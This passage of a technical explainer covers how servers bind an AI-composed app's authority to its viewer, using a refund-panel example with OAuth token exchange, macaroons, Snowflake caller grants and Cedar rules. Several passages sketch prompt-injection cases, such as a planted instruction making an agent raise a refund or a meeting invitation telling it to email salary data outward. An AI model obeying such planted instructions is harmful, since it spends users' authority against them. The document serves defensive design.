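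Switching the assistant to the developer's own rights might not have helped, because a developer can often read the whole database. Limiting the assistant's access would have helped. Willison points out that a read-only connection would have blocked the route the data leaked through, and a credential without access to the private table would have kept the assistant from reading the secrets.

### The overlap of viewer and app

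The fourth answer applies both limits at once:

> effective authority = viewer's permissions ∩ permissions granted to the app

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, the set of members that two sets share. Here each set contains particular actions on particular objects, such as a $90 refund on order 81542. An action goes ahead only if it is in both the viewer's set and the app's.

For Priya, the viewer's set contains refunds of up to $100 in her own region. The app's set contains refunds of up to $500 on any order. A $90 refund in her region is in both, so it succeeds. A $400 refund is only in the panel's set, so it fails. Daniel's own set goes up to $5,000, so a $450 refund succeeds, but one for $2,000 is in his set and not in the panel's. The four answers give Priya and Daniel these limits:

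| The panel runs with | Priya can refund | Daniel can refund |
|---|---|---|
| Lena's rights (author) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The viewer's rights | $100, in her own region | $5,000 |
| The panel's service identity | $500 | $500 |
| The overlap of viewer and panel | $100, in her own region | $500 |

The overlap is always contained in the viewer's permissions, so it satisfies the binding guarantee. It is also contained in the app's permissions, which limits what a badly written panel can do when someone with broad permissions opens it. The drawback is that Daniel has to make his $2,000 refund somewhere else, presumably on the payment system's own screens.

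Snowflake offers this arrangement under the name *restricted caller's rights*, for stored procedures as well as apps. Snowflake's *Restricted caller’s rights* and its guide to securing apps describe how it works:

1. A developer creates the app, which belongs to a role. At this point the app can use none of its viewers' privileges.
2. An administrator issues *caller grants* to that role. Each one names a kind of operation and where the app may perform it, such as reading a certain view.
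3. A viewer opens the app, and the app sends a query on the viewer's behalf.
4. The database checks whether the viewer holds the necessary privilege, and whether a caller grant covers it.
5. The query runs if both checks pass. Otherwise it fails.

Suppose a viewer can read a table and add rows, but the caller grants cover only reading. The app can read the table for that viewer but can't add rows. A caller grant never gives anyone a new privilege. In the payroll example, an administrator could let the app read the payroll table on its viewers' behalf, but a viewer without payroll access would still see no payroll data. An account administrator who opened the app would see the data, but the app could not use that administrator's privileges to drop the table.

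Code that runs this way also can't get around the limit by switching to another role or creating a new procedure with broader rights. Administrators can still make the limit nearly meaningless by using a form of Snowflake's caller grant that covers every privilege the viewer holds on an object. Snowflake advises using that form sparingly because it may include privileges that nobody anticipated.

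Red Hat built a demonstration of the overlap for agents, using departments in place of database privileges. A user named Bob belongs to Finance and Admin. Working directly, he can open three of five documents: a financial report, a set of admin policies and a public summary. He then delegates to an agent with access to Finance and Engineering. Bob and the agent share only Finance, so through the agent he can open only the financial report and the public summary. Another agent in the demonstration has access to every department, but it can't show Bob the HR guidelines because he has no HR access.

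The rule also works for longer chains. In the same demonstration, Alice belongs to Engineering and Finance. If she delegates to Bob's agent, access to both departments remains. If that agent then calls a reviewing agent with access to Engineering and Admin, only access to Engineering remains. Adding an agent can reduce access but never increase it, as long as the server knows everyone in the chain. The system refuses any agent request that has no user behind it, so work like the three o'clock report needs a separate arrangement. The demonstration is a small example, and Red Hat did not measure how well the rule works in a real company.

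The overlap protects viewers only if someone trustworthy chooses the app's permissions, and who chooses them varies by product. In Snowflake, an administrator does. On Databricks, developers choose from broad *scopes*, such as access to SQL queries or files, and each user consents to them once. Workspace administrators can restrict which scopes developers may choose.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the composing agent more control. Its programming agent, Claude Code, can publish interactive pages called artifacts, and since July 2026 these pages have been able to use *connectors*, which are links to outside services such as an issue tracker. A page can call only the connectors that Claude declares when publishing it. Each call runs through the viewer's own account, including calls that post a message or change a record, so two people who open the same dashboard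 may see different data. This applies the overlap to an agent-composed interface, but an agent misled by a planted instruction could declare a connector that the page doesn't need. As a second check, before a page first uses a connected app, Anthropic shows the viewer which tools it will use and lets them turn off individual ones. Anthropic's *Share artifacts* mentions an exception to the use of viewers' accounts. Claude Data dashboards have a live-sharing option, still in beta, that shows colleagues results from the author's connection.

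The app's permissions also need to be specific enough for the job. A Databricks scope can block the refund panel from files, and a Snowflake caller grant can limit it to one table, but neither can express "refunds up to $500". The payment system has to enforce that limit because refunds are defined there.

### Tools that need more than the viewer has

Some useful tools have to read data that their viewers are not allowed to read. For example, Priya may want to know whether late deliveries cause more refunds in her region than elsewhere. To answer, a server has to add up refunds from every region, but Priya can read the rows only for her own. Under the overlap rule, the panel would count refunds in her region and could not show anything about the others.

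This objection is serious because both easy workarounds are bad. The company could let Priya read every region's orders, but that would give her thousands of customer records just to show her one number. Or Lena could run the panel with her own rights, but that would bring back the payroll problem.

A better solution is to make the calculation a separate operation on the server. A developer writes a procedure, `refund_rate_by_region(month)`, that reads all the orders with its own permissions and returns one percentage for each region. Somebody reviews it, and an administrator gives support staff permission to call it. Priya still can't read the rows. When the panel calls the procedure on her behalf, the server checks that she may call it. The binding guarantee holds because Priya could make the same call without the panel.

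The password program on Unix is safe for the same reason. It has far more power than the person running it, but its code uses that power for one narrow purpose. Owner's-rights procedures in databases are a natural way to build such operations, and Snowflake's *Understanding caller’s rights and owner’s rights stored procedures* states that they cannot change the state of the session that called them. Snowflake's *High-level caller privileges* describes a grant, PROGRAM USAGE, that lets an app with restricted caller's rights call stored procedures, including these. The grant applies to a whole schema (a named group of database objects), a database or an account, so it would be wise to keep the reviewed operations in their own schema.

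The guarantee doesn't prevent foolish permissions. A company could satisfy it by redefining the action, writing an operation called `refund_anything`, letting everyone call it, and claiming that every refund was permitted. But a separate operation puts all the extra power into one short piece of code that a person can review before anyone uses it. The reviewer should check that no input can widen what the operation does. For example, a month is a safe input for the refund calculation, but a fragment of SQL would let the caller write a different query. The reviewer should also consider what the result reveals, since a total over a single order discloses that order's amount.

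The composing agent must not be able to write or change these operations. It can give the panel a button that calls `refund_rate_by_region`, as it can for any other operation Priya may use. If it could also create procedures that run with Lena's rights, the panel would again run with the author's rights, and a model would be responsible for limiting them.

### When several people share a session

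Lena, Priya and Daniel might work with one agent in a group chat. Lena asks for a refund panel, Priya adds an order to it, and Daniel tells the agent to go ahead. The server then has to decide whose authority the refund uses.

Claude Tag is a version of Claude that teams can use in Slack, the workplace chat service. In shared channels, it uses its own service accounts, and administrators decide what it can reach. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* argues that when several people are steering the agent, no single person's permissions would be the right choice every time. Originally, the agent used no personal credentials in shared channels, so nobody could use the channel to get into a colleague's private documents. Anthropic also presented predictability as a benefit, since what the agent could do never depended on who asked.

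But this gives everyone in the channel the same access. Oasis Security's *Claude Tag* gives the hypothetical example of a marketer who joins a channel to help with a product launch. She has never had access to the company's data warehouse, but she asks the agent for a sales figure and gets it. No one checks her permissions, because she is in a channel that has access.

PromptQL's *User-authorized Multiplayer AI* argues for the opposite rule. The agent has no credentials of its own, and for each request it acts with the permissions of whoever is directing it. For scheduled work with nobody present, PromptQL would use the identity of the person who set up the schedule. This keeps the action attributable to a person, but it also goes back to running with the author's rights. All three companies sell products that fit their arguments, which is a reason to judge the arguments on their merits.

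The two designs have become more similar. According to Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Tag, which is still in public beta, a person who assigns the agent a task in a channel can let it use their own connectors for that task. In *Claude Tag*, dsebastien dates the change to September 2026.

For an interface, PromptQL's rule seems the better starting point, because a click is easier to attribute than a conversation. Several people may have shaped the panel, but the request to issue a refund comes from one person's session. The refund should use only the permissions shared by the panel and the person who clicks, so the limit is $500 for Daniel and $100 for Priya. The server shouldn't combine the permissions of everyone present, or Priya could raise her limit by inviting Daniel to the chat. Using only the permissions they all share would be safe, but Daniel's limit would drop to $100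 whenever Priya joined.

That stricter rule does make sense for anything that everyone sees. If Daniel asks for a finance report and the agent posts it in the chat, Priya can read it whether or not she has access to finance data. PromptQL's rule checks only whether Daniel may read the report. The agent should post only what everyone in the chat may read, or post a panel that fetches the data that each person may read when they open it.

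Using the clicker's authority also doesn't prevent one person from changing what another person's click does. Suppose Priya asks in the chat for a $400 refund on an order in another region. The agent adds it to the panel, and Daniel clicks, thinking he is approving a $40 refund he asked for earlier. The server receives a valid request from Daniel and issues the refund, so Priya has in effect used his authority without his noticing. The retailer could reduce this risk by having the server hold Priya's request as pending until Daniel opens it in his own session, sees the order, the amount and Priya's name, and approves or rejects it. If he approved it, the refund would use his authority, and the log would show that she had asked for it.

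## How does the viewer's identity reach the server?

The refund service, the part of the retailer's payment system that accepts refund requests, can apply Priya's $100 limit only if it can link the request to her. Her click passes through several programs before it reaches the service. At each step, the sending program presents a *credential*, a piece of data such as a key or token that the receiving program accepts as proof of who is asking or what they may do.

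The chain starts when Priya signs in. The retailer's *authorization server*, which checks her password and issues tokens, gives the panel's server an access token in her name. The panel's server keeps that token and gives her browser a session cookie, a long random value that the browser sends back with every later request. Her click then travels like this:

| Hop | Credential | What it establishes |
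|---|---|---|
| Browser to panel's server | Session cookie | The request comes from the browser where Priya signed in |
| Panel's server to authorization server | Priya's access token and the panel's own key | The panel wants to act for Priya |
| Panel's server to refund service | A new token, valid only at the refund service | The panel is acting for Priya |
| Refund service to card processor | The retailer's merchant key | The retailer is paying |

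The card processor has no record of Priya and accepts any refund that carries the retailer's key, so the refund service is the last program that can check her limit.

The ordinary software around the language model attaches the credentials at each of these hops, and no model holds them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) makes this a firm requirement even when an agent calls the tools, since a hidden instruction could otherwise lead the model to use or reveal the credentials.

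If the panel is an MCP App, the host, instead of the browser, adds an access token to each request it sends to the retailer's MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the 28 July 2026 revision, requires the token on every HTTP request. But the protocol makes authorization optional, and a server that communicates with its client through local input and output takes its credentials from its environment. A developer therefore can't assume that every MCP request identifies a person.

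### Identity comes from the session

An agent might write the panel so that each request includes the line `user = priya`. If the server relied on that line, Priya could change it to `user = daniel` and refund $5,000. The agent could also fill in Daniel's name itself, without Priya changing anything. Fields such as `role`, `region` and `limit` have the same weakness.

The server should instead identify the viewer by looking up the session cookie in its own records. The form can still ask which colleague took the customer's call, since that name is only data and grants no permissions.

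*Browser-Anchored Trust* (Cunningham, 2026) applies this rule to a read-only assistant for booking software that many businesses share. The signed-in browser obtains a token that identifies the user and the business and expires after ten minutes. The server adds the business from the token to every database query. The assistant's tools have no parameter for the business, so a misled model can't request another business's customers. The prompt includes the staff member's profile number to help the model interpret "my appointments", but the permission checks don't rely on it.

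Identifiers for unfinished work need the same care. If the panel saves a half-completed refund as draft 7731, it later sends that number back as an ordinary argument, and anyone might guess it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating such a number as proof of identity. It recommends storing the work under the user ID from the verified token, so that Daniel can't open Priya's draft by entering 7731 in his own session.

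Browsers may automatically attach a cookie to a request even when a different website triggered the request. Attacks that exploit this are called *cross-site request forgery*. To prevent them, Cunningham's token endpoint requires a second value that the application gives to its own pages and that other sites can't read.

### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is a family of standards for giving software limited access to a person's account. An OAuth token can specify an *audience*, meaning the service that should accept it. Priya's access token has the panel's server as its audience, so the refund service should reject it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how the panel's server can trade it for a token that the refund service will accept. The standard is also known as RFC 8693, and the exchange works as follows:

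1. The panel's server sends Priya's token to the authorization server, proves its own identity and names the refund service as the target.
2. The authorization server checks the token and decides whether this panel may act for Priya. Her token can include a field called `may_act` that names a program allowed to do so.
3. The authorization server issues a new token for the refund service.
4. The panel's server sends the refund request with the new token.

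The new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss":   "retailer-login",
  "sub":   "priya",
  "act":   { "sub": "refund-panel" },
  "aud":   "refund-service",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp":   "14:01"
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is the person whose authority the request uses. The actor, `act`, is the program acting for her. The audience is `aud`. The remaining fields give the issuer, the kind of operation and the expiry time, which real tokens express as a number of seconds. The authorization server signs the whole token, so if the panel changed "priya" to "daniel", the signature would no longer match.

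The authorization server makes the panel prove its own identity in step 1 because, without that check, a thief with Priya's first token could trade it for tokens to other services. Jones and colleagues also point out that the exchange doesn't tie the two tokens together. Cancelling the original does not automatically cancel the new one, which may keep working until it expires. The new token in their example lasts 60 seconds, so it could outlast a cancelled original only briefly.

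### Delegation and impersonation

The token has an `act` field, so it expresses *delegation*, meaning that the panel acts for Priya under its own recorded identity. Without that field, the token would express *impersonation*, and the refund service could not distinguish the panel from Priya.

Jones and colleagues allow the authorization server to limit an impersonating token by scope, by time or to a single use, so the token need not carry all of the viewer's permissions. The refund service would still hold Priya to her $100 limit. But it can apply the panel's own $500 limit only if it can detect that the panel is involved. With an impersonating token it can't, so Daniel's $2,000 refund would look like one from the payment system's own screens and would go through. An investigator would also find only Daniel's name in the log.

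If a panel calls an agent and the agent calls the refund service, the token can hold one `act` field inside another. The outer field identifies the current actor, and the inner ones record the earlier actors. Jones and colleagues say a server must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, not on the earlier ones.

Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf*, which describes the department demonstration, reverses the layout in RFC 8693 by putting the agent in `sub` and the user, Alice, in `act` in its sample tokens. The demonstration also checks the permissions of everyone in the chain of nested `act` fields, which the standard does not do. This stricter check is good for security, but a refund service that followed RFC 8693 would interpret Red Hat's token as Alice acting for the agent, and might then look up the wrong party's permissions. A retailer could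 keep the standard layout and still narrow permissions by having the authorization server reduce the token's scope at each exchange. The nested fields would then only be needed as a record of how the request got there.

### Authorizing one payment

The scope `refunds:create` covers every refund that Priya may issue. Under the Model Context Protocol, when an MCP server refuses a request because a scope is missing, the client should ask for that scope together with those it requested earlier, so its token can also become broader during a session.

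Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, add a parameter named `authorization_details` for more precise permissions. For Priya's refund it might be:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type":     "refund",
  "order":    "81542",
  "amount":   "60.00",
  "currency": "USD"
}]
```

Protocol Explorer's *OAuth 2.0 — Rich Authorization Requests (RAR)* illustrates the idea with a bank payment. The authorization server puts the approved details in the access token, and the payment service enforces them. Similarly, if something changed the refund to $90 after the authorization server issued the token, the refund service would compare that amount with the one in the token and refuse the refund.

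In an agent-composed panel, the agent may have filled in the order number, so the token can still contain the wrong order. The authorization server therefore needs to show Priya the details in a window that the agent cannot draw in, or compare them with a record of what she approved. Each refund also needs its own token request, because nobody knows the amount until Priya enters it.

According to *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), RFC 9396 doesn't define how a client can find out which details a server expects, so developers must agree on them separately. The draft proposes a way for clients to look them up, along with standard error messages for requests that lack the necessary details. The gap in RFC 9396 is tolerable for the refund panel because the retailer runs both the client and the server and should be the one to define what a refund contains.

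### Making a stolen token useless

An ordinary access token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who has it. If Priya's token for the refund service leaks into a log file, whoever reads the log can use it until it expires.

*Proof of possession* closes this gap by tying the token to a cryptographic key pair. The token identifies a public key, and the sender signs each request with the matching private key, which it never transmits. Someone who copies the token from a log can't sign requests because they don't have the private key.

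Kasselman and colleagues describe two ways of doing this for an agent or another program. In the first, the program signs a short proof that contains an audience, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of its identity token. The proof can also include hashes of other tokens, so the panel's server could tie its proof to the token that names Priya. In the second, the program signs parts of the HTTP request, including a hash of its contents. If a machine between the panel's server and the refund service changed $60 to $90, the signature check would fail.

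A thief could still record a complete signed request and send it again. Short lifetimes help, and the refund service can also reject any request whose unique number it has already received. However, proof of possession does not protect against a panel whose own server is faulty or compromised, because that server has the private key and can sign bad requests.

Cunningham ties each token to the viewer's internet address instead. That is easier to build, but everyone in an office may share one address, and a viewer's address can change when they move from office Wi-Fi to a phone connection.

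### Why MCP servers may not forward a token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits the simplest way to get Priya's identity to the refund service, which is for the retailer's MCP server to forward the token it received from the host. An MCP server must reject any token not issued for it, and when it calls another service it must use a separate token from that service's authorization server.

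Suppose the refund service did not check each token's audience and so accepted tokens meant for other services. Priya also uses a scheduling tool, which receives a token in her name whenever she changes a shift. Anyone who broke into that tool could present the token to the refund service and issue refunds as Priya.

Model Context Protocol gives further reasons not to forward the token. Forwarding can let a client get around rate limits and other checks that depend on who the token was for. It can also cause the refund service's log to attribute a request to the wrong program.

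A server can follow this rule and still fail to bind the panel to its viewer, because the separate token doesn't have to represent Priya. If the MCP server signed in to the refund service with its own broad account, it would satisfy the rule because it would forward no token, but every viewer would get that account's permissions. Token exchange, or a separate sign-in by each viewer, gives the server a token that represents the viewer.

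The same guidance describes a confused deputy problem that can arise earlier, while a user is granting access. Some MCP servers connect users to another company's service and use one fixed client name there for all of them. Once Priya has approved that name, the other company may store a cookie and stop asking for her approval. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server and send Priya a link. If she clicks it, the cookie suppresses the approval screen, and the MCP server sends the attacker a code that can be exchanged for access in her name. To prevent this, the MCP server must get Priya's approval itself, separately for each client.

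### The unfinished standards

RFC 8693 and RFC 9396 are published standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but neither was written for AI agents. Several people have proposed additions. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and it lapses after at most six months unless somebody renews or replaces it, so a draft's existence is weak evidence that it will become a standard.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed a way for users to authorize agents to act for them. No working group adopted the draft, and it expired in February 2026. The IETF group that deals with the identity of running software did adopt a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by 9 September 2026 a working-group draft had replaced the original.

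McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards offer no consistent way to describe a delegated actor across token types. Red Hat's reversed fields are a small example of this problem. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) and *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) both combine existing OAuth features. Kumar's version, dated 30 August, uses token exchange to narrow an agent's authority and ties tokens to their senders.

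A retailer building its panel in October 2026 can use published standards for the path from Priya's click to the refund service. The agent-specific conventions may change, so it would be sensible to keep the code that reads them in one place.

### Lovable's gateway

Lovable (2026) describes a product it sells, in which the app never receives the viewer's real credential. Each viewer connects their own account, and Lovable encrypts the resulting credential and stores it on its servers. An administrator decides which outside services, or connectors, an app may use and with what scope.

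If the refund panel ran on Lovable with the payment system as a connector, Priya's click would go through these steps:

1. The panel names the connector and the operation, and gives Lovable's gateway a short-lived key tied to Priya's sign-in.
2. The gateway checks that the stored credential belongs to the workspace and project making the call.
3. The gateway rebuilds the request with the one base address registered for that connector, whatever host the panel supplied. It rejects paths that try to smuggle in another host or climb out of the permitted directory.
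4. The gateway removes Lovable's own authentication headers, attaches Priya's credential and forwards the request.

The order of the last two steps helps protect Priya's credential. In an ordinary app, a hidden instruction could change the address in a request and so send the credential to an attacker's server. Here the gateway fixes the destination before it attaches the credential, and the app can't change the registered address.

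Fixing the address a request goes to doesn't control which operation it performs. A planted instruction to refund $95 on an order in Priya's region would still go to the correct address with her credential attached, and only the payment system's rules could stop it. Results also come back through the app, and Lovable acknowledges that its design reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that a builder will read data passing through their own app.

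Lovable claims that audit logs will show who did what, because each call carries the real person's identity. That is better than logging every call under one shared account. But if the payment system receives only Priya's credential, with nothing to identify the panel, the call is impersonation as Jones and colleagues define it. The payment system could not then apply the panel's $500 limit, although an administrator could still restrict the connector's scope, for example to read-only access.

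### AWS's propagation of user context

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, passes information about the user through the agent to the services that hold the data. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* reports AWS's account of the design, which uses a customer-records system shared by Sales and Finance.

An employee signs in with a company account, through Amazon Cognito in the example, and the sign-in system adds attributes such as their department to their token. Each request to the agent includes this token. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, the service that runs the agent, validates the token and can reject the request before the agent starts. When the agent later queries another service, it can pass on the employee's details, and that service decides what to return.

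The three services in the example limit access differently. DynamoDB, a database, can restrict the agent to records for the user's department. Salesforce applies its own sharing rules for the individual user. Bedrock Knowledge Bases, which searches documents, filters results by department using each document's labels.

AWS claims that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries." This is believable where the agent's credential cannot reach other people's records, but harder to accept for the document search, where AWS says the filter works at the application layer. For stricter isolation, AWS recommends separate knowledge bases with their own access policies. The claim depends on which credential the agent presents to each service, which Help Net Security doesn't specify. If an agent could read every department's records and only added "Sales" to its query, a faulty query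 could return Finance's records too.

Departments are also a coarse way to describe people. Priya and a colleague in another region both work in support, so a rule based on department would show them the same orders. To distinguish them, the retailer would have to add a region to the token or have the refund service look it up.

### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

In token exchange, the panel's server has to contact the authorization server whenever it needs a narrower token. A *macaroon* is a capability token that its holder can narrow without contacting the authorization server. Narrowing a grant before passing it on is called *attenuation*, and each condition added to a macaroon is called a *caveat*.

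Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and produces a short tag. Anyone who has the key can compute the tag, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the tag to the key. Let *K* be a secret that only the refund service holds. When Priya opens the panel, the refund service issues token T-309, records that it belongs to her, and computes a tag from *K*. Priya then enters a $60 refund on order 81542. The panel's server wants a helper agent to submit it, so it adds three caveats first:

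| Text | Tag |
|---|---|
| T-309 | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "T-309") |
| order = 81542 | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "order = 81542") |
| amount ≤ 60 | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "amount ≤ 60") |
| time < 14:05 | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "time < 14:05") |

Each tag becomes the key for the next line. The helper receives the four lines of text but only the last tag, *s*₃. When the helper submits the refund, the refund service starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *s*₃. It then tests every caveat against the request. A $60 refund on order 81542 at 14:02 passes, and a $90 refund fails.

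If a planted instruction tells the helper to delete "amount ≤ 60", the helper will need a new final tag, HMAC(*s*₁, "time < 14:05"), but it has *s*₃ and cannot compute *s*₁ from it. It can add a caveat, such as "amount ≤ 500", but the old limit still applies because every caveat must hold. The panel's server still has *s*₀ and could issue a wider token at any time, so the caveats do not protect against that server.

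The helper could also submit the same $60 refund twice before 14:05. An *invocation-bound token*, which is valid for a single call, would prevent this. The panel's server could replace "amount ≤ 60" with "amount = 60", name the refund operation, and add a call number that the refund service accepts only once. It could instead add a hash of the entire request, so that changing any detail would make the token fail. If the token also required proof of possession, a thief who copied it before the helper used it couldn't submit the refund first.

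Offline narrowing has drawbacks. The authorization server handles every token exchange, but it has no record of caveats added offline and can't reject them. Checking the chain requires *K*, which also lets a service create new tokens, so the retailer shouldn't share *K* widely. The refund service must also refuse any token with a caveat it can't interpret. Even a valid chain only sets an upper limit on access, so the refund service still has to check Priya's current permissions when the request arrives.

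### When no viewer is present

The three o'clock refund report runs without a viewer's session. The retailer can run it under a service identity or let it keep using a person's authority after that person has gone home.

Software usually does the latter with a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens without another sign-in. Jones and colleagues expect that a token exchange will not normally produce one, but allow it when the user is absent. Under the current MCP specification, a client may request this kind of access but must not assume the request will be granted, and servers should not list it as a requirement.

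Lovable offers both arrangements. In *session-bound* mode, an app can use Priya's account only while she is signed in and using the app. In *offline* mode, the app can act for her at other times, such as for an overnight sync. An administrator has to enable this mode separately for each connector.

Session-bound access limits what the panel's author can do. Lena could write code that collects every viewer's customer records at midnight, but the code would have no authority if no session were open. According to Lovable, a workspace that has turned off offline access has no stored token that the builder, an administrator or Lovable's own AI can read. In Cunningham's design, signing out also takes effect immediately, because the server rejects every token issued before the user logged out.

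Lovable also claims that each session-bound request "provably originated from that user's live session." Even if that is right, Priya may not have clicked anything, because a script in her open panel can send requests from the same session. Session-bound access limits such a script to sending requests while she is using the panel.

Offline access removes that time limit. A planted instruction that reaches the panel on Friday evening could use Priya's authority all weekend, while nobody is watching the screen. If she leaves the company and nobody revokes the refresh token, the app may keep trying to act as her. The payment system can still refuse its requests if somebody has closed her account there, but a request in her name is no longer a sign that she is at work.

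Many overnight jobs don't need that much authority. The agent could prepare a list of proposed refunds at 3:00 a.m. under a service identity that can read orders but can't pay anyone. Priya would open the list at nine and approve each refund in her own session. If a job must run under her authority, she could authorize a token before she leaves, with caveats that limit it to one report on one month's orders in her region, between 3:00 and 3:10. The job wouldn't need a refresh token, and the token she authorized would expire long before she came in.

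## How does the server decide when an action arrives?

When Priya clicks the refund button, the refund service receives an order number, an amount and a token showing that she is acting through the panel. It must then decide whether she may make that refund at that moment.

The *decision point* is the component that works out whether the rules allow a request, and the *enforcement point* is the component that blocks the request or lets it through. Both can be part of the refund service, or the service can ask a separate decision service and enforce its answer. In short pseudocode:

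```
handle(request):
  viewer, app = verify(request.token)        # authenticate
  begin transaction
    order  = find_and_lock(request.order)    # resolve the object
    rights = read_and_lock(viewer, app)      # load current permissions
    if permitted(rights, "refund", order, request.amount):
        save_refund(order, request.amount)
        record("allowed")
    else:
        record("denied")
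  commit transaction
```

A *transaction* is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. The function `permitted` is the decision point, and the code around it is the enforcement point. If the token is invalid or the order doesn't exist, the function stops without saving a refund.

Suppose order 8841 cost $250, belongs to Priya's region (West) and has had no refunds. `permitted` runs five tests:

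1. Priya holds the refund permission.
2. The order belongs to her region.
3. The amount is above zero and within her $100 limit.
4. The amount is within the panel's $500 limit.
5. The amount is no more than what remains of the order's price.

The third test requires an amount above zero because −$400 is below every limit, and a poorly written service might charge the customer $400. The fifth test checks a business rule, but it uses the same order record, so it makes sense to run it here.

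Priya's $60 request passes all five. Her $140 request fails the third. The log then contains:

| Field | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:20:04 | 09:21:37 |
| Request number | r-501 | r-502 |
| Viewer and app | priya, refund-panel | priya, refund-panel |
| Action | refund $60 on order 8841 | refund $140 on order 8841 |
| Facts used | region West, viewer limit $100, panel limit $500 | region West, viewer limit $100, panel limit $500 |
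| Decision | allowed | denied |
| Reason | all tests passed | amount above viewer's limit |
| Result | refund 3307 | none |

The log includes the facts used in the decision because Priya's limit may have changed by the time somebody investigates. The service saves the refund and its log entry in one transaction, so neither can exist without the other. In an example of a denied call, Surapani and colleagues also record the rule that matched and link each entry to earlier ones with a hash, which exposes later tampering.

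### Where the check can sit

A company could put the check in a gateway that all tool calls pass through, in the service that performs the action, or in the database.

| Place | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Caller, tool and arguments | The order's region or remaining value |
| Application service | Caller, arguments, order and business rules | Why the agent proposed the action |
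| Database | The rows a query touches, and the viewer if the service passes it on | Actions outside the database, such as a card payment |

Amazon's agent gateway illustrates the first row. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule that lets only a user named John process refunds, and only below $500. (The stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule uses `< 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500.) In these rules the resource is always the gateway, and AWS lists the call's input as the only available context. The gateway can therefore compare an amount with a fixed number, but it can treat "8841" only as a string of digits. It can also use the history of calls, as in an AWS example that allows a transfer only if the receiving account appeared in a balance lookup within the past hour.

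The application service has all the facts the guarantee requires. If a developer forgets the check on one endpoint, a database rule can sometimes compensate, because it applies to a query regardless of which endpoint sent it.

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for a check, including some closer to the model. A check near the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one near the resource. In their example, a meeting invitation contains a hidden request to email salary data to an outside address. The email gateway receives a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside mail or send this message. A guard in the agent's runtime could detect that the request came from the invitation.

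Binding doesn't depend on where a request originated, so the refund service should make the decisive check. A gateway or database rule can also refuse requests, but neither should be able to approve one that the service has refused.

The server still has to check an action when it arrives, even if the app passed a check before anyone opened it. Retool, which sells a builder for internal apps, analyses the code an agent writes and rejects it if the person building the app lacks edit access to a data source the code uses. This is a useful limit on authors, but it can't establish what a later viewer may do.

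### Roles, attributes and relationships

The refund service needs an answer to the question "may this app, for Priya, refund order 8841?" Three families of rules approach it differently.

*Role-based* rules attach permissions to jobs. Priya has the support role, and support staff may issue refunds. This is easy to administer, but the permission doesn't depend on the order, its region or the amount. An administrator could create a role called "support, West, up to $100", but would soon have a role for every combination. Agents make the problem worse because one agent may work for many people. *RBAC Isn't Enough for AI Agents* (nate, 2026), published by the gateway company Zuplo, gives the example of an internal agent that touched files belonging to eight people on behalf of four requesters in under a minute. A single role for that agent would have to cover everything any of the four might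 need.

*Attribute-based* rules compare facts about the person, the object and the request. For example, Priya may refund the order if it is in her region and the amount is within her limit. The panel's limit adds one more comparison. nate objects that the necessary facts are often in an application's data, not in the token. This is a strong objection to making the whole decision at a gateway, but the refund service can load the order itself. Surapani and colleagues raise the more general concern that the facts must come from a trusted source, not from the agent.

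*Relationship-based* rules follow links between people and objects. For example, they would let Priya refund order 8841 because she belongs to West's support team, the order belongs to West, and support teams may refund their region's orders. These rules work well for shared folders and nested groups, where access may depend on a long chain of links, but they don't naturally cover the refund amount.

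Surapani and colleagues conclude that agent systems need a mixture, and the refund panel does too. It can use a role for the basic permission and attributes for the region and the two limits. Relationships would be worth adding if the retailer let staff share individual cases or had teams within teams. Whichever family it uses, the system must check both Priya and the panel.

### A rule in Cedar

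Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present a language for writing such rules outside the application's code. Most of them worked at Amazon Web Services, which uses Cedar in its products. Priya's permission and the panel's limit might look like this, with amounts in whole dollars:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
) when {
  resource.region == principal.region &&
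  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= principal.refundLimit
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when {
  context.app == "refund-panel" && context.amount > 500
};
```

Cedar denies a request unless at least one `permit` rule matches, and any matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. Rule order makes no difference. Here the `permit` rule sets the viewer's limit and the `forbid` rule sets the app's, so only actions within both limits are allowed.

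*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that if a rule causes an error during evaluation, Cedar leaves it out of the decision. This is safe for a `permit` rule, because skipping one can only cause more requests to be refused. But suppose Daniel requests a $2,000 refund through the panel and the service doesn't supply `context.app`. The `forbid` rule causes an error, Cedar ignores it, and the finance team's own `permit` rule allows the refund.

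Cedar's validator can catch such mistakes before anyone uses the rules. It checks the rules against a schema that lists the required and optional facts for each request, and it requires a rule to test that an optional fact is present before reading it. The service must still supply the required facts. A retailer could also write the panel's limit as a condition inside each `permit`, so that a missing fact causes a refusal.

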